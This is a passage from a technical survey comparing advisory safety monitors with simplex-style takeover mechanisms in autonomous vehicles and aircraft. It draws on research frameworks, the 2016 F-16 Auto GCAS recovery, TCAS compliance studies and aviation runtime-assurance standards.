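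The decision logic can reduce false stops by waiting for several invalid verdicts in a row before it stops the vehicle. Suppose a healthy sensor fails one check in 100 at random, and the service runs 20 checks per second. If a single invalid verdict stopped the vehicle, a false stop would occur about every five seconds. Requiring two in a row would reduce this to about one every eight minutes, and requiring three to about one every 14 hours. Each extra check adds 50 milliseconds of delay. The benefit is smaller if errors come in bursts, as when one piece of debris causes many failures in succession.

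Another remedy is hysteresis, which makes the condition for returning to normal operation stricter than the condition for leaving it. For example, the vehicle might slow down when a confidence score falls below 0.8 and speed up again only when the score rises above 0.9. A score that wavered between 0.79 and 0.81 would then cause one change of mode instead of many.

The table below combines both remedies with a default for when no verdict arrives. The times are illustrative. An expired verdict counts as unknown, and if no row applies, the mode stays the same.

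| Current mode | Condition | Next mode |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Two invalid verdicts in a row | Stopped |
| Normal | No valid verdict for 0.5 s | Slow |
| Slow | Two invalid verdicts in a row | Stopped |
| Slow | No valid verdict for 10 s | Stopped |
| Slow | Every verdict valid for 5 s | Normal |
| Stopped | Every verdict valid for 5 s, and the operator agrees | Slow |

Even a table this small can have gaps. A sensor that failed every second check would leave the vehicle in normal mode indefinitely, because it would never produce two invalid verdicts in a row or go half a second without a valid one. A rule that responded to three invalid verdicts among the last ten would detect this fault.

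Timers also don't help when the adaptation itself changes whether the claim is true. Suppose a sensor is accurate enough only at low speed. The vehicle slows down, the claim becomes valid, the vehicle speeds up, and the claim fails again. A five-second wait only makes the cycle longer. The decision logic needs a model to predict whether the claim would still hold at the higher speed before it can break the cycle.

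### ENTRUST

The ENTRUST method has such a model. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* demonstrates it on a different underwater vehicle, which gathers ocean data with three sensors. The software chooses which sensors to switch on and how fast to travel, under four requirements:

- The vehicle takes at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements per 10 metres.
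- The sensors use at most 120 joules per 10 metres.
- Among the configurations that meet both limits, the software picks the one with the lowest cost.
- If it finds no suitable configuration within two seconds of a change in a sensor's measurement rate, the vehicle's speed drops to zero.

In the worked example, the cost function is E + 200/v, where E is the sensor energy per 10 metres in joules and v is the speed in metres per second. The software considers 147 configurations, which combine the seven ways to have at least one sensor on with 21 speeds between 1 and 5 m/s.

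The vehicle starts with sensors 2 and 3 on, at 2.8 m/s. Each takes four measurements per second, so together they take about 29 over 10 metres. Sensor 3 then degrades to one measurement per second. The total falls to about 18, of which only 13 are accurate enough. The loop responds as follows:

1. The monitor step registers the new rate.
2. The analyse step updates a model of the sensors and uses PRISM, a tool that calculates probabilities and averages for systems with random behaviour, to test all 147 configurations. It discards those that break a limit and selects the cheapest of the rest, which is sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 m/s.
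3. The plan step puts the changes in order: switch sensor 1 on, switch sensor 3 off, then adjust the speed.
4. The execute step carries them out.

The vehicle travels faster after the fault than before it. Sensor 1 uses more energy but takes five measurements per second, so the new pair collects about 28 over 10 metres even at the higher speed. A simple rule such as "slow down when a sensor degrades" would have excluded this option.

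The team ran the vehicle in a simulator for 2,100 seconds with three periods of sensor faults. The software found a configuration that met the requirements in each period. With a fixed configuration, the vehicle would have collected only 13, 15 and 7 accurate measurements per 10 metres then. The team also ran 30 experiments each for vehicles with three, four, five and six sensors, varying the energy figures and the weights in the cost formula. The software used a suitable configuration whenever one existed and otherwise stopped the vehicle.

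Once a system switches off a faulty component, it gets no new data that could show the component has recovered. The vehicle in ENTRUST therefore briefly switches degraded sensors back on to test them.

Testing the 147 configurations took less than 1.5 seconds, not far below the two-second limit. The time grows exponentially with the size of the system, and according to the study, this version is suitable for up to hundreds of configurations. With a larger system, the vehicle could stop because the calculation took too long, even if a good configuration existed. Stopping is a reasonable default for a vehicle gathering data in open water, but less so in a shipping lane.

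### *AC-ROS* and MoDALAS

ENTRUST tests its requirements on a model of the vehicle. *AC-ROS* (2020) instead evaluates an assurance case on live data, as *ACCESS* does, and then acts on the result. It is for robots that use the Robot Operating System (ROS), a common software framework in which programs exchange messages over named channels.

*Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Langford, 2022) explains the method with a rover that patrols a set of waypoints. Each piece of evidence in the rover's assurance case is a function of live data. One function checks that the rover has visited every waypoint within the allotted time. The software evaluates the whole case at regular intervals and whenever a function fails. One module of the case is an argument that the rover can navigate safely with all its sensors, and another is an argument that it can do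 so with only some of them.

If the case is not satisfied, the software selects one of the tactics that designers have prepared, based on when each tactic applies and what effects it should have. One tactic might switch obstacle detection from cameras to a laser scanner. The robot might have to slow down first to reduce the risk of a collision during the switch. The software then publishes the tactic's commands on the robot's channels.

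Langford assumes that the prepared tactics cover every combination of failures. With ten functions, there are 1,023 possible combinations, so each tactic would have to cover many of them. The software would also need a default for any combination the designers overlooked.

*AC-ROS* tested its framework on EvoRally, a one-fifth-scale autonomous vehicle. This goes further than the *ACCESS* and Troupe experiments, which stopped at the verdict. However, Langford's chapter on the framework has no experimental results section, so it offers little evidence of how quickly or reliably the vehicle adapted.

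*AC-ROS* starts to adapt only after live data have failed a check. Langford's second framework, MoDALAS, can respond earlier when the problem lies in a machine-learned component. It uses a "behavior oracle", a model that predicts how well the component will perform in the current conditions. Langford illustrates the need for one with an image classifier with a test accuracy of 91%. Nobody can tell in advance whether a simulated raindrop on the lens will make the classifier's answer wrong or have no effect.

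The requirements in MoDALAS refer to the oracle's predictions. If the predicted performance is too poor, the requirement fails and the system adapts to stop relying on the component. Langford's rover has a camera and an ultrasonic range finder, so it could, for example, slow down and use the range finder. MoDALAS can also treat a requirement as partly satisfied, which should prevent a small shortfall from triggering a large change. However, if the oracle wrongly predicts good performance, the rover will keep relying on the component.

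### Conditional Safety Certificates

The systems above belong to a single vehicle, but some machines must work safely with equipment from other manufacturers. *WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2015) describes Conditional Safety Certificates, or ConSerts, for these machines. A certificate lists several guarantees in order of preference. Each guarantee has conditions, which can be demands on other machines or "runtime evidence", meaning any true-or-false check made during operation. Experts review the safety argument before the certificate is issued, and software evaluates the conditions in the field.

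Their example is a tractor that pulls a baler. The baler controls the tractor's speed and steering, and one hazard is that the tractor starts moving by itself while it should be standing still. The agricultural safety standard rates how dependable a protection must be. Near houses, where people are more likely to be close by, this hazard requires level d. Elsewhere the less demanding level c is enough. In simplified form, the certificate's rules are:

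- Full automation everywhere, if the tractor guarantees level d
- Full automation away from houses, if the tractor guarantees level c and its GPS position is away from houses
- Limited operation, always

Limited operation excludes automated steering and starting from standstill. It needs no evidence, so it is available even if every sensor and data link has failed, and the baler defaults to it when no advice arrives.

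Suppose the tractor guarantees only level c and loses its GPS signal. The evidence about its position can only be true or false, not "unknown". If the software counts missing evidence as false, the baler drops to limited operation, which is the cautious result. This works only if no rule requires evidence to be false. A rule that allowed full automation when "near houses" was false would allow it as soon as the signal disappeared. A tractor on the edge of a village could also switch repeatedly between levels as its GPS position wavered, so ConSerts need hysteresis too.

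Schneider and colleagues present the baler as an illustration and report no experiments with it.

### MAPLE-K

The RoboSAPIENS project adds a separate check, called "Legitimate", between the plan and execute steps, and calls the extended loop MAPLE-K. Baxter and colleagues explain that the plan step may use neural networks, which adapt well but can't always guarantee that a plan meets the safety requirements. They therefore rule out neural networks for the Legitimate step. Nothing may adapt the Legitimate step, although another loop may adapt the plan step.

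In the formal model, the Legitimate step waits for a plan and checks it. It then sends either a "plan accepted" signal to the execute step, which starts work, or a "plan rejected" signal back to the plan step. A developer has to supply the check, which can use the plan, the recorded sensor data and the results of the analysis.

The model also allows the steps to run in parallel, so the plan step can respond to a new anomaly while the Legitimate step is still checking the previous plan. This saves time, but it carries a risk like that of a stale verdict. The plan is stored in the shared knowledge, so the execute step could receive an approval for one plan and then read a newer, unchecked one. An implementation could prevent this by including the plan's version number in the approval. Baxter and colleagues also offer a simpler model that runs the steps in sequence.

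They tested the loop on the TurtleBot, first in simulation and then on the physical robot. In many scenarios with much of the scanner's view blocked, the robot still navigated effectively, though more slowly. They do not report how many plans the Legitimate step rejected or whether any unsafe plan reached it. The test therefore shows that the full loop can run on a real robot, but gives little evidence of how well the check works.

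Other work from the project dates from 2025 and 2026, and most of it concerns the parts around the Legitimate step:

- In July 2025, *Search-based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels* (2025) described the project as still implementing the loop. The study generates routes that should make a ship adapt, in order to test whether the plan and Legitimate steps respond properly.
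- In August 2025, *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) reported that a mobile robot from the Spanish company PAL Robotics was due to receive the loop.
- *UAMTERS* (2026) applies mutation analysis, which inserts small faults to find out whether a set of tests detects them. Its purpose is to measure the quality of the tests that support the Legitimate step.
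- Sartaj, Boudjadar and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs*, asked 16 practitioners to try a tool that helps designers identify uncertainties. They gave its usefulness an average of 3.75 out of 5.

The designers' tool could help a team decide what the Legitimate step should check, and the generated routes could help test that step. The most important evidence would be the share of unsafe plans the step blocks and the share of safe plans it blocks by mistake, but these studies were not designed to measure either. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, the project aims for technology readiness level 4, which means validation in a laboratory.

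### From advice to veto

A check is advisory if the decision logic can go ahead after a negative result, as it can with the *ACCESS* service. In MAPLE-K, the execute step does not start without the acceptance signal, so the Legitimate step has a veto and isn't purely advisory, even though it sends no commands to motors.

The decision logic can still change the vehicle's behaviour if the *ACCESS* service crashes. But if the Legitimate step crashes, no plan receives approval, so the robot can no longer adapt unless the designers have provided another way to do so.

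The table orders the systems roughly from advice to veto:

| System | What triggers adaptation | Options | What has the last word | Place on the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ACCESS* service | The decision logic reads an invalid verdict | Any response the designers programmed | The decision logic | Advice |
| *AC-ROS* | A failed check on live data | Prepared tactics | The adaptation loop | Automatic response |
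| MoDALAS | A prediction that a learned component will perform poorly | Ways to avoid relying on the component | The adaptation loop | Automatic response |
| ENTRUST | A change in a sensor's measurement rate | Configurations that pass verification, or zero speed | The adaptation loop | Limit on the options |
| ConSerts | A change in the evidence or the connected machines | Functions covered by the current guarantee | The certificate's rules | Limit on the options |
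| MAPLE-K | An anomaly | Plans that pass the Legitimate step | The Legitimate step | Veto |

In AC-ROS and MoDALAS, the same software evaluates the requirements and changes the robot's behaviour. It has no veto over a separate planner, and it doesn't give advice either, because there is no independent recipient who could disregard the result. ENTRUST has a similar structure, and its verification also rules out configurations. In systems under human supervision, ENTRUST can submit a major change to an operator for approval, so the operator has a veto too.

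Whether a system advises or takes control depends on how engineers connect it, not on how it evaluates the evidence. *AC-ROS* would become advisory if it published its chosen tactic and another component decided whether to use it. The taxiing aircraft's commands to continue, slow down or stop could likewise be advice or a takeover.

A veto is weaker than a simplex takeover in that it blocks a change but leaves the current behaviour in place, and that behaviour may be the problem. If the Legitimate step rejects every plan for dealing with a blocked scanner, the robot will keep driving with the scanner blocked. In Baxter and colleagues' example, the robot therefore uses a default safe plan when the step rejects the original one. The default plan then has the role of the baseline controller in simplex, and the Legitimate step has the role of the decision module. A simplex guarantee would require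 a proof that the default plan is safe from every state in which the robot might need it, and Baxter and colleagues do not give one.

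## What advice can guarantee compared with a takeover

A simplex architecture can guarantee that a vehicle stays in its safe set if the proof's assumptions hold. An advisory service by itself can guarantee only that it publishes a correct verdict within a certain time. Whether the vehicle avoids the hazard depends on whether the decision logic responds in time.

### Stopping distance

The following case is illustrative. A vehicle drives at v = 10 m/s towards an obstacle and can brake at a = 5 m/s². The total delay, τ, runs from the moment the sensors could first detect the obstacle to the moment the brakes take hold. To stop in time, the vehicle needs a distance of:

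d = vτ + v²/(2a)

Braking takes 10 metres in any design, so only the delay changes the stopping distance. With a simplex switch and a delay of 0.15 seconds, the vehicle travels 1.5 metres before it brakes and needs 11.5 metres to stop.

An advisory service that evaluates a large assurance case is slower. Suppose each evaluation takes 0.8 seconds, as it did for 1,369 model elements in the tests by Wei and colleagues, and evaluations run back to back. If an obstacle appears just after one evaluation has read the sensor data, only the next evaluation can detect it, so the verdict can take two evaluations, or 1.6 seconds, to arrive. If the decision logic then takes 0.4 seconds to poll the service, replan and apply the brakes, the total delay is 2.0 seconds and the vehicle needs 30 metres.

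| Design | Total delay | Distance before braking | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex switch | 0.15 s | 1.5 m | 11.5 m |
| Advisory service, 0.05 s per evaluation | 0.5 s | 5 m | 15 m |
| Advisory service, 0.8 s per evaluation | 2.0 s | 20 m | 30 m |
| Advisory service, decision logic may ignore it | No upper limit | No upper limit | No distance suffices |

The second row shows that slow evaluation causes most of the gap. A service that took 0.05 seconds to re-run only the rules about obstacles would need just 3.5 metres more than the switch. Faster software doesn't help with the last row, because the formula assumes that braking eventually starts.

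Designers can solve that problem by programming the decision logic to brake within 0.4 seconds of every invalid verdict, and proving that it does. The vehicle is then guaranteed to stop within 30 metres if the verdict arrives within 1.6 seconds and the response follows within 0.4. Like a simplex guarantee, this one depends on correct sensor data and working brakes. It also depends on a correct response from the decision logic, which may be some of the most complex software in the vehicle.

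The delay lowers the vehicle's maximum safe speed even if nothing goes wrong. If the sensors can detect obstacles 20 metres ahead, the vehicle can safely drive at up to 13.4 m/s with the switch, but only 7.3 m/s with the slower service.

A service can still be useful where it guarantees nothing. For example, if the obstacle appears 25 metres ahead of the vehicle with the slower service, the vehicle brakes for the last 5 metres and hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s instead of 10 m/s.

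### How often a hazard goes unaverted

Where engineers cannot prove that the decision logic will respond, they can estimate how often it does. Suppose the service detects 99% of hazards in time, and the decision logic acts in time on 95% of the hazards that the service detects. These figures are also illustrative. The share of hazards averted is:

0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405

The remaining 5.95% of hazards consists of 1% that the service misses and 4.95% that it detects but the decision logic fails to act on. A perfect detector would only reduce the total to 5%, while raising the response rate from 95% to 99% would reduce it to about 2%. With the same detector, a takeover mechanism that acted in time on 99.9% of detected hazards would not avert 1.1% of all hazards.

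The response rate must be measured on responses to real hazards. Decision logic may respond promptly to routine warnings but more slowly in an emergency, when it has to plan around several obstacles. An average over all verdicts would then overstate the response rate in emergencies.

### The limits of observation

Computer scientists have studied the same limit in programs, whose behaviour they describe as a sequence of actions. A monitor that only observes can detect that a sequence violates a property, but it cannot prevent the violation, so it cannot enforce the property.

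*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) illustrates what enforcement requires with a security rule that a program must not send anything after a read. A monitor can enforce this rule only if it can delete or control every action that might break it. An advisory service cannot delete or control any of the vehicle's actions, so it cannot enforce any property that the vehicle can violate.

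The theory normally treats any next action as possible, but analysing the program beforehand may show that some sequences cannot occur. If engineers prove that the decision logic always brakes after an invalid verdict, they rule out the vehicle driving on. The service and the decision logic then ensure the property together, although the service still controls nothing. This is the theoretical counterpart of the 30-metre guarantee.

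Monitors that can intervene have limits too. According to *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, a monitor that can only terminate a program can enforce only safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. A mechanism that could only cut a rover's motors might keep it from driving into a wall, but could not bring it back to its charging station. Monitors that can also suppress and insert actions can enforce more properties, though enforcing some of them would take an infeasible amount of memory. In a physical system, blocking a command does not remove the momentum a vehicle already has, so a simplex switch has to act early.

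In enforcement theory, a monitor is "strongly transparent" if it leaves every valid execution unmodified. An advisory service always meets this standard because it modifies nothing, but a takeover mechanism fails it whenever it overrides a safe command.

### The F-16 recovery of May 2016

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a hard turn in an F-16 over Arizona. Hobbs and colleagues put the turn at nearly 9 g, while The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16’s Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) gives a figure of up to 8.4 g. The aircraft went into a dive and fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 feet in under ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues describe the sequence of warnings:

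- At 12,500 feet, the instructor, who was watching from another aircraft, radioed "two recover", an order to end the dive.
- At about 11,000 feet, a recorded voice in the cockpit called "altitude, altitude", and the instructor repeated the order.
- At 9,000 feet, the instructor shouted it a third time. At the same moment, the aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took control.
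- At around 8,000 feet, the cockpit voice changed to "pull up".

Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled the nose up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers, says on its *Auto GCAS* page that the pilot regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled up harder.

The early warnings were correct, but the pilot was unconscious and could not act on them. At the average rate of descent, only about four seconds separated the first radio call from the automatic recovery, so even a conscious pilot would have had little time. An autonomous vehicle whose decision logic has frozen would likewise be unable to act on a warning.

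One rescue shows that a takeover can work where advice cannot, but it does not show how often this happens. Lockheed Martin's count of 12 saves leaves out failures and unnecessary recoveries. The pilot can also interrupt an Auto GCAS recovery or switch the system off, and it does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. In those situations, Auto GCAS protects the F-16 no more than an ignored warning would.

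### How often pilots follow collision-avoidance advice

Airliners provide measured data on compliance with safety advice. Their Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) monitors nearby aircraft and, if a collision seems possible, issues a "resolution advisory" that instructs the pilot to climb, descend or level off. The pilot normally has to carry out the manoeuvre. Pritchett (2014), in *Can we automate compliance to collision avoidance resolution advisories*, notes that compliance is "surprisingly low" even though it takes priority over all other air traffic management.

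The most detailed figures come from *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a study for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. It used 12 months of radar data from the busiest European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. The data contained 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. Michalski and Drozdowski could not assess 144 of these, which only told pilots to avoid certain vertical speeds.

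They assessed the rest by two methods. The strict method compares the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with the speed the advisory required. The lenient method allows the pilot five seconds to react and then assumes a normal rate of acceleration.

Suppose an aircraft is descending at 2,100 feet per minute when the pilot receives an instruction to level off. If the pilot reacts after five seconds and then reduces the descent rate by about 480 feet per minute every second, the aircraft is still descending at about 650 feet per minute eight seconds after the instruction. The lenient method counts this as following the advisory, but the strict method may count it as an opposite response because the aircraft is still moving in the wrong direction.

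By the strict method, pilots followed 38% of advisories and responded in the opposite direction to 34%. By the lenient method, they followed 55% and responded in the opposite direction to only 1%. The results also vary with the type of advisory:

| Instruction | Number | Followed (strict) | Followed (lenient) | No response or opposite response (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 22% | 30% | 26% |
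| Descend | 122 | 25% | 34% | 27% |
| Stop descending | 353 | 42% | 65% | 6% |
| Stop climbing | 406 | 44% | 61% | 3% |

The lenient method seems fairer, since the strict one can penalise a pilot for the time the aircraft needs to change direction. IATA, the airlines' trade association, also recommends the lenient method. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary of the study, suggests that settling the question may require data recorded on board the aircraft. Even by the lenient method, pilots responded wrongly or not at all to about a quarter of the instructions to climb or descend.

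Many responses were in the right direction but too weak, and an advisory can occur when the aircraft would have missed each other anyway, so these figures do not mean that half of all advisories led to danger. Among close encounters with an instruction to descend, the average vertical separation was 407 feet when the pilot followed the instruction by the strict method, 295 feet when the response was too weak and 60 feet when the pilot responded in the opposite direction. This suggests compliance helps, but the averages come from only four, twelve and two encounters respectively.

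The radar study did not examine why pilots failed to comply. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not followed* reports a joint survey with IATA of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries. The survey found that pilots did not follow 15% of advisories, mainly because they could see the other aircraft. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the radar study also found poor compliance at high altitude, where aircraft approach each other faster and pilots are less likely to see the other aircraft in time.

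Crews sometimes did not comply with TCAS advisories, or manoeuvred too weakly or too strongly, so Airbus developed a function that flies the advisory automatically when the autopilot is on. The advisory stays the same, but an automatic response replaces the pilot's decision. According to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*, 33% of Airbus A330s and 31% of the A320 family operated with the function in September 2021. SESAR, a European air traffic research programme, simulated extending it to all aircraft with TCAS. SESAR's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* reported significant safety benefits if the autopilot responded within four seconds.

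### How programmed logic differs from a pilot

The pilots' figures do not predict how often software would follow advice. A pilot needs several seconds to react, may be busy or startled, and may judge the advisory unnecessary. Programmed decision logic can read the verdict many times per second and give the same response whenever its inputs and internal state are the same. Engineers can test it in millions of simulated cases and sometimes prove that it always brakes when advised to. For simple, well-tested logic, an estimated response rate of 95% could be far too low.

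Software fails more systematically than people do. If the designers forget a case, every vehicle with that software will ignore the advice in that case, whereas an experienced pilot might improvise.

Software can be designed to ignore advice for some of the same reasons pilots do. A designer who has dealt with many false alarms might let a clear camera image outweigh an invalid verdict, much as a pilot might trust a view of the other aircraft over the advisory. By the lenient method, pilots followed 40% of instructions to climb when they were already climbing, but 25% when they were descending. Software could also follow advice less often when it conflicts with the current plan, if its decision logic weighs safety advice against the drawbacks of changing that plan.

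If the decision logic includes a neural network, its behaviour may be hard to predict, and engineers would need to measure how often it responds to advice, as EUROCONTROL did for pilots.

### Advantages of advice, and how far they hold

Advice has some advantages over a takeover, though most are smaller than they first appear.

The decision logic can check a false alarm before acting on it, whereas a false takeover moves the controls at once. Because of this risk, the developers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

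However, checking takes time. In the stopping example, waiting for a second invalid verdict from the slower service would add 0.8 seconds, and the vehicle would need 38 metres instead of 30. A faster mechanism can also avoid false alarms by acting later, when the danger is clearer. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers used the results to set a limit under which an automatic recovery was not a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. A service with a two-second delay has to issue its warning earlier than that, on weaker evidence. For fast hazards, advice may therefore produce more false alarms than a takeover.

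An advisory service can operate without a verified baseline controller, which saves a lot of work if the safe set is hard to compute. Much of this saving disappears if engineers want to guarantee that the vehicle responds safely, because they must then show that some controller can carry out the response and that the response is safe in the circumstances. A baseline controller can also be simple. The one in the F-16 performs a single manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up, and Black-Box Simplex does not require a verified one.

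With advice, the system's decision logic can choose from many responses to find one that suits the mission. In the ENTRUST study, for example, the underwater vehicle sped up after a sensor fault. Takeover mechanisms usually have a few prepared responses, and these can conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area. A mechanism that deals with the most urgent danger first might avoid the ground but cross the boundary.

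More capable takeover mechanisms can reduce this problem. A system for avoiding other aircraft considers nine manoeuvres. An integrated design can rule out those that would cause a different collision, but it costs much more and takes much longer to develop. The decision logic also needs time to find a better response. ENTRUST took up to 1.5 seconds to compare its options, and the vehicle in the stopping example would travel 15 metres in that time.

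The strongest advantage of an advisory service seems to be that it can check claims that take a long time to assess or that cover the whole system. A simplex decision module must decide within one control cycle, usually from the vehicle's current state. An advisory service can take minutes or weeks to judge whether a sensor is failing more often than the assurance case assumed, or whether a camera-based detector still performs as well as it did in testing.

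These claims do not strictly require advice, since a slow monitor could trigger a takeover instead. But an immediate change of controller is rarely the best response to a gradual rise in a failure rate. Shorter missions or earlier maintenance would often be better, and choosing between them requires information about the whole operation. However, a service slow enough to check such claims may be too slow for sudden hazards. In the stopping example, the slower service could not prevent a collision with a stationary obstacle that appeared less than three seconds ahead.

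An advisory service is more convenient if the monitoring rules change often, because engineers can add a rule without changing the control loop. A simplex architecture is more convenient if the advanced controller changes often, because engineers can replace that controller without repeating the safety proof, although a change to the decision module may require a new proof.

Even so, an update to the service can change how the vehicle behaves, because the decision logic uses its verdicts. Engineers have to test the service and the decision logic together after each update.

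### Effects of failures

The table below compares the effects of a single failure in a simplex architecture and in an advisory service. The effects differ most when the decision logic is at fault, because an advisory service depends on that logic, while a simplex architecture treats it as part of the untrusted software. A missed hazard has much the same effect in both.

A monitor can realistically fail to give any advice. In a 14-day sample of 122,068 airline flights, Michalski and Drozdowski found that the collision-avoidance system TCAS was out of service, switched off or missing on 1,715, or 1.4%. On another 696 flights, the system was in a mode that warns of nearby traffic but gives no instructions to avoid it.

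| Failure | Effect with an advisory service | Effect with a takeover mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Missed hazard | The decision logic gets no warning and has to rely on its own checks | The advanced controller stays in charge, and the vehicle may leave the safe set |
| False alarm | The decision logic can wait or slow down, but the vehicle stops needlessly if the logic always halts | The baseline controller interrupts the mission, and its manoeuvre may be dangerous if the state estimate is wrong |
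| Late verdict | The vehicle travels further before it responds, and may hit the obstacle | The vehicle may leave the safe set before the baseline controller takes over, so the guarantee no longer applies |
| Ignored advice | The hazard continues as if there were no monitor | The advanced controller cannot refuse the takeover, but an operator may be able to switch the mechanism off |
| Silent monitor | The vehicle continues without protection unless the decision logic responds to missing messages | Depending on the switch's default, the advanced controller continues without protection or the baseline controller takes over |
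| Faulty decision logic | It may misread the verdict or choose an unsafe response, and the service cannot correct it | The baseline controller takes over before the vehicle leaves the safe set, though the mission may fail |

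## What must be verified, and how advice and takeover are combined

An advisory service cannot correct faulty decision logic, so if a safety case relies on the service's verdicts, engineers have to show that the decision logic responds to those verdicts properly. Showing this may be harder than verifying the service itself.

### Where the burden of proof falls

A simplex architecture lets engineers leave the advanced controller mostly unverified and concentrate on verifying the parts around it. In *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues place most of the certification burden on the monitor and the switching logic. The baseline controller also needs verification, unless the design checks that controller's plans during operation, as Black-Box Simplex does.

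The verification burden for an advisory service depends on whether the safety case takes credit for the advice, meaning that it claims a lower risk because the service exists.

| Part | Simplex architecture | Advice with safety credit | Advice without safety credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Detects the danger while the baseline controller can still avert it | Publishes a correct verdict within a set time | Does not disturb the vehicle |
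| Switch | Passes on the right command | No switch | No switch |
| Safe response | Works from every state in which the switch may select it | Works from every state in which the decision logic may select it | False verdicts cause no dangerous response |
| Decision logic | No proof needed | Responds correctly and in time to every verdict | Safe enough without the service |

Taking credit for advice leads to a problem, which follows from four premises:

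1. The safety case claims that the vehicle avoids a hazard because the service detects it and the vehicle responds.
2. The service sends no commands, so the response has to come from the decision logic.
3. If a component's failure would defeat a safety claim, engineers must verify that component as rigorously as the claim demands.
4. The decision logic contains the complex software that nobody could verify, which was the reason for adding a monitor.

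The first three premises imply that the decision logic is safety-critical. Together with the fourth, they imply that the service cannot support the claim, because the claim still depends on the software that engineers could not verify.

A designer can avoid this conclusion by giving up the claim and treating the service as an extra precaution. The premise about rigour is hard to reject, because aviation standards already assign each function an assurance level according to the effect of its failure, from A for catastrophic to D for minor. The software that implements the function inherits that level. Whether the premise about unverifiable software holds depends on the vehicle. It is plausible for a planner that uses a neural network, but the underwater vehicle's Last Response Engine is a state machine simple enough for machine-checked proofs.

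### A small rule for handling the verdict

Engineers can also separate the handling of the verdict from the rest of the decision logic. Let g_plan be the goal that the complex planner chooses and g_safe a safe goal such as stopping. A small rule then determines the goal that reaches the controller:

- g_out = g_plan, if the latest verdict is valid and has not expired
- g_out = g_safe, otherwise

This rule takes a few lines of code, so engineers can verify it without verifying the planner. They also have to show that the planner cannot bypass the rule, that the rule still runs if the planner freezes, and that the controller can carry out the safe goal.

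A rule that meets these conditions has the structure of a simplex switch. The planner serves as the advanced controller, and the safe goal and the controller that pursues it serve as the baseline controller. The service is still advisory in the sense that it has no authority of its own, but the vehicle as a whole now contains a takeover mechanism.

A rule that switches the vehicle to a safe goal after an invalid verdict does not yet provide a simplex guarantee. A simplex module switches to the baseline controller while that controller can still keep the system safe, whereas an invalid verdict means only that part of an assurance argument has lost its support. The verdict might come too late for the vehicle to stop, so engineers would have to prove that it always arrives while the safe goal is still achievable. If they let the planner override the rule, the safety claim depends on the planner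 again.

Separating the rule can still save a lot of work. *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies*, by Neogi, Young and Dill, describes a small NASA drone with a similar design. One program, Safeguard, warns when the drone is approaching a boundary, such as that of a no-fly zone, and another estimates the risk from the battery, the engine, the wind and people nearby. A selector compares their outputs with a table stored before the flight and sends the autopilot a mode change. The drone holds its position after an early warning from Safeguard while the operator decides what to do, but lands immediately after an urgent alert.

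The team identified more than 90,000 possible software test cases, of which 472 were relevant failures. After removing duplicates, they tested all 92 remaining cases, fixed the errors and retested the cases. The test cases for a complex planner would be very unlikely to reduce to so few.

The landing is the weak point because a commercial autopilot flies it, and that autopilot was the only onboard software the team had not developed to NASA's software standards. The selector might therefore choose correctly but still depend on less trustworthy software to carry out its choice.

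### What aviation guidance requires

An aviation standard from 2021, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, sets requirements for an architecture based on simplex. Its designation is ASTM F3269-21, and it revises a 2017 edition. Brat and Pai (2023), in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, give NASA's preliminary recommendations, which mostly agree with it. The main requirements are:

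| Part | ASTM F3269-21 | Brat and Pai |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Validate untrusted data, check all data for consistency, and state their update rate, accuracy, precision and latency | Confirm that the monitor's inputs are valid and trusted |
| Monitor | Detect behaviour that will make the system unsafe, then select and activate a recovery function | Keep working under conditions that make the monitored system fail |
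| Switching | Always have exactly one source of output, and cause no harmful jolts | Keep the response stable |
| Recovery function | Use only trusted data, be ready when selected, and keep the system within its limits | Be correct and safe from any state in which the monitor may trigger it |

An advisory service alone does not meet the ASTM standard, because the monitor has to activate the recovery function itself. The standard's input requirements would still improve a service like the one in *ACCESS*, which accepts old readings because it never checks their time stamps. The standard also requires designers to quantify every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery. An advisory design needs the same calculation, including the decision logic's response time.

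ASTM F3269-21 limits where an aircraft may rely on the architecture. Let R₁, R₂, … be the sets of operating conditions in which each recovery function works, and M₁, M₂, … the sets in which each monitor works. The coverage is:

D = (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

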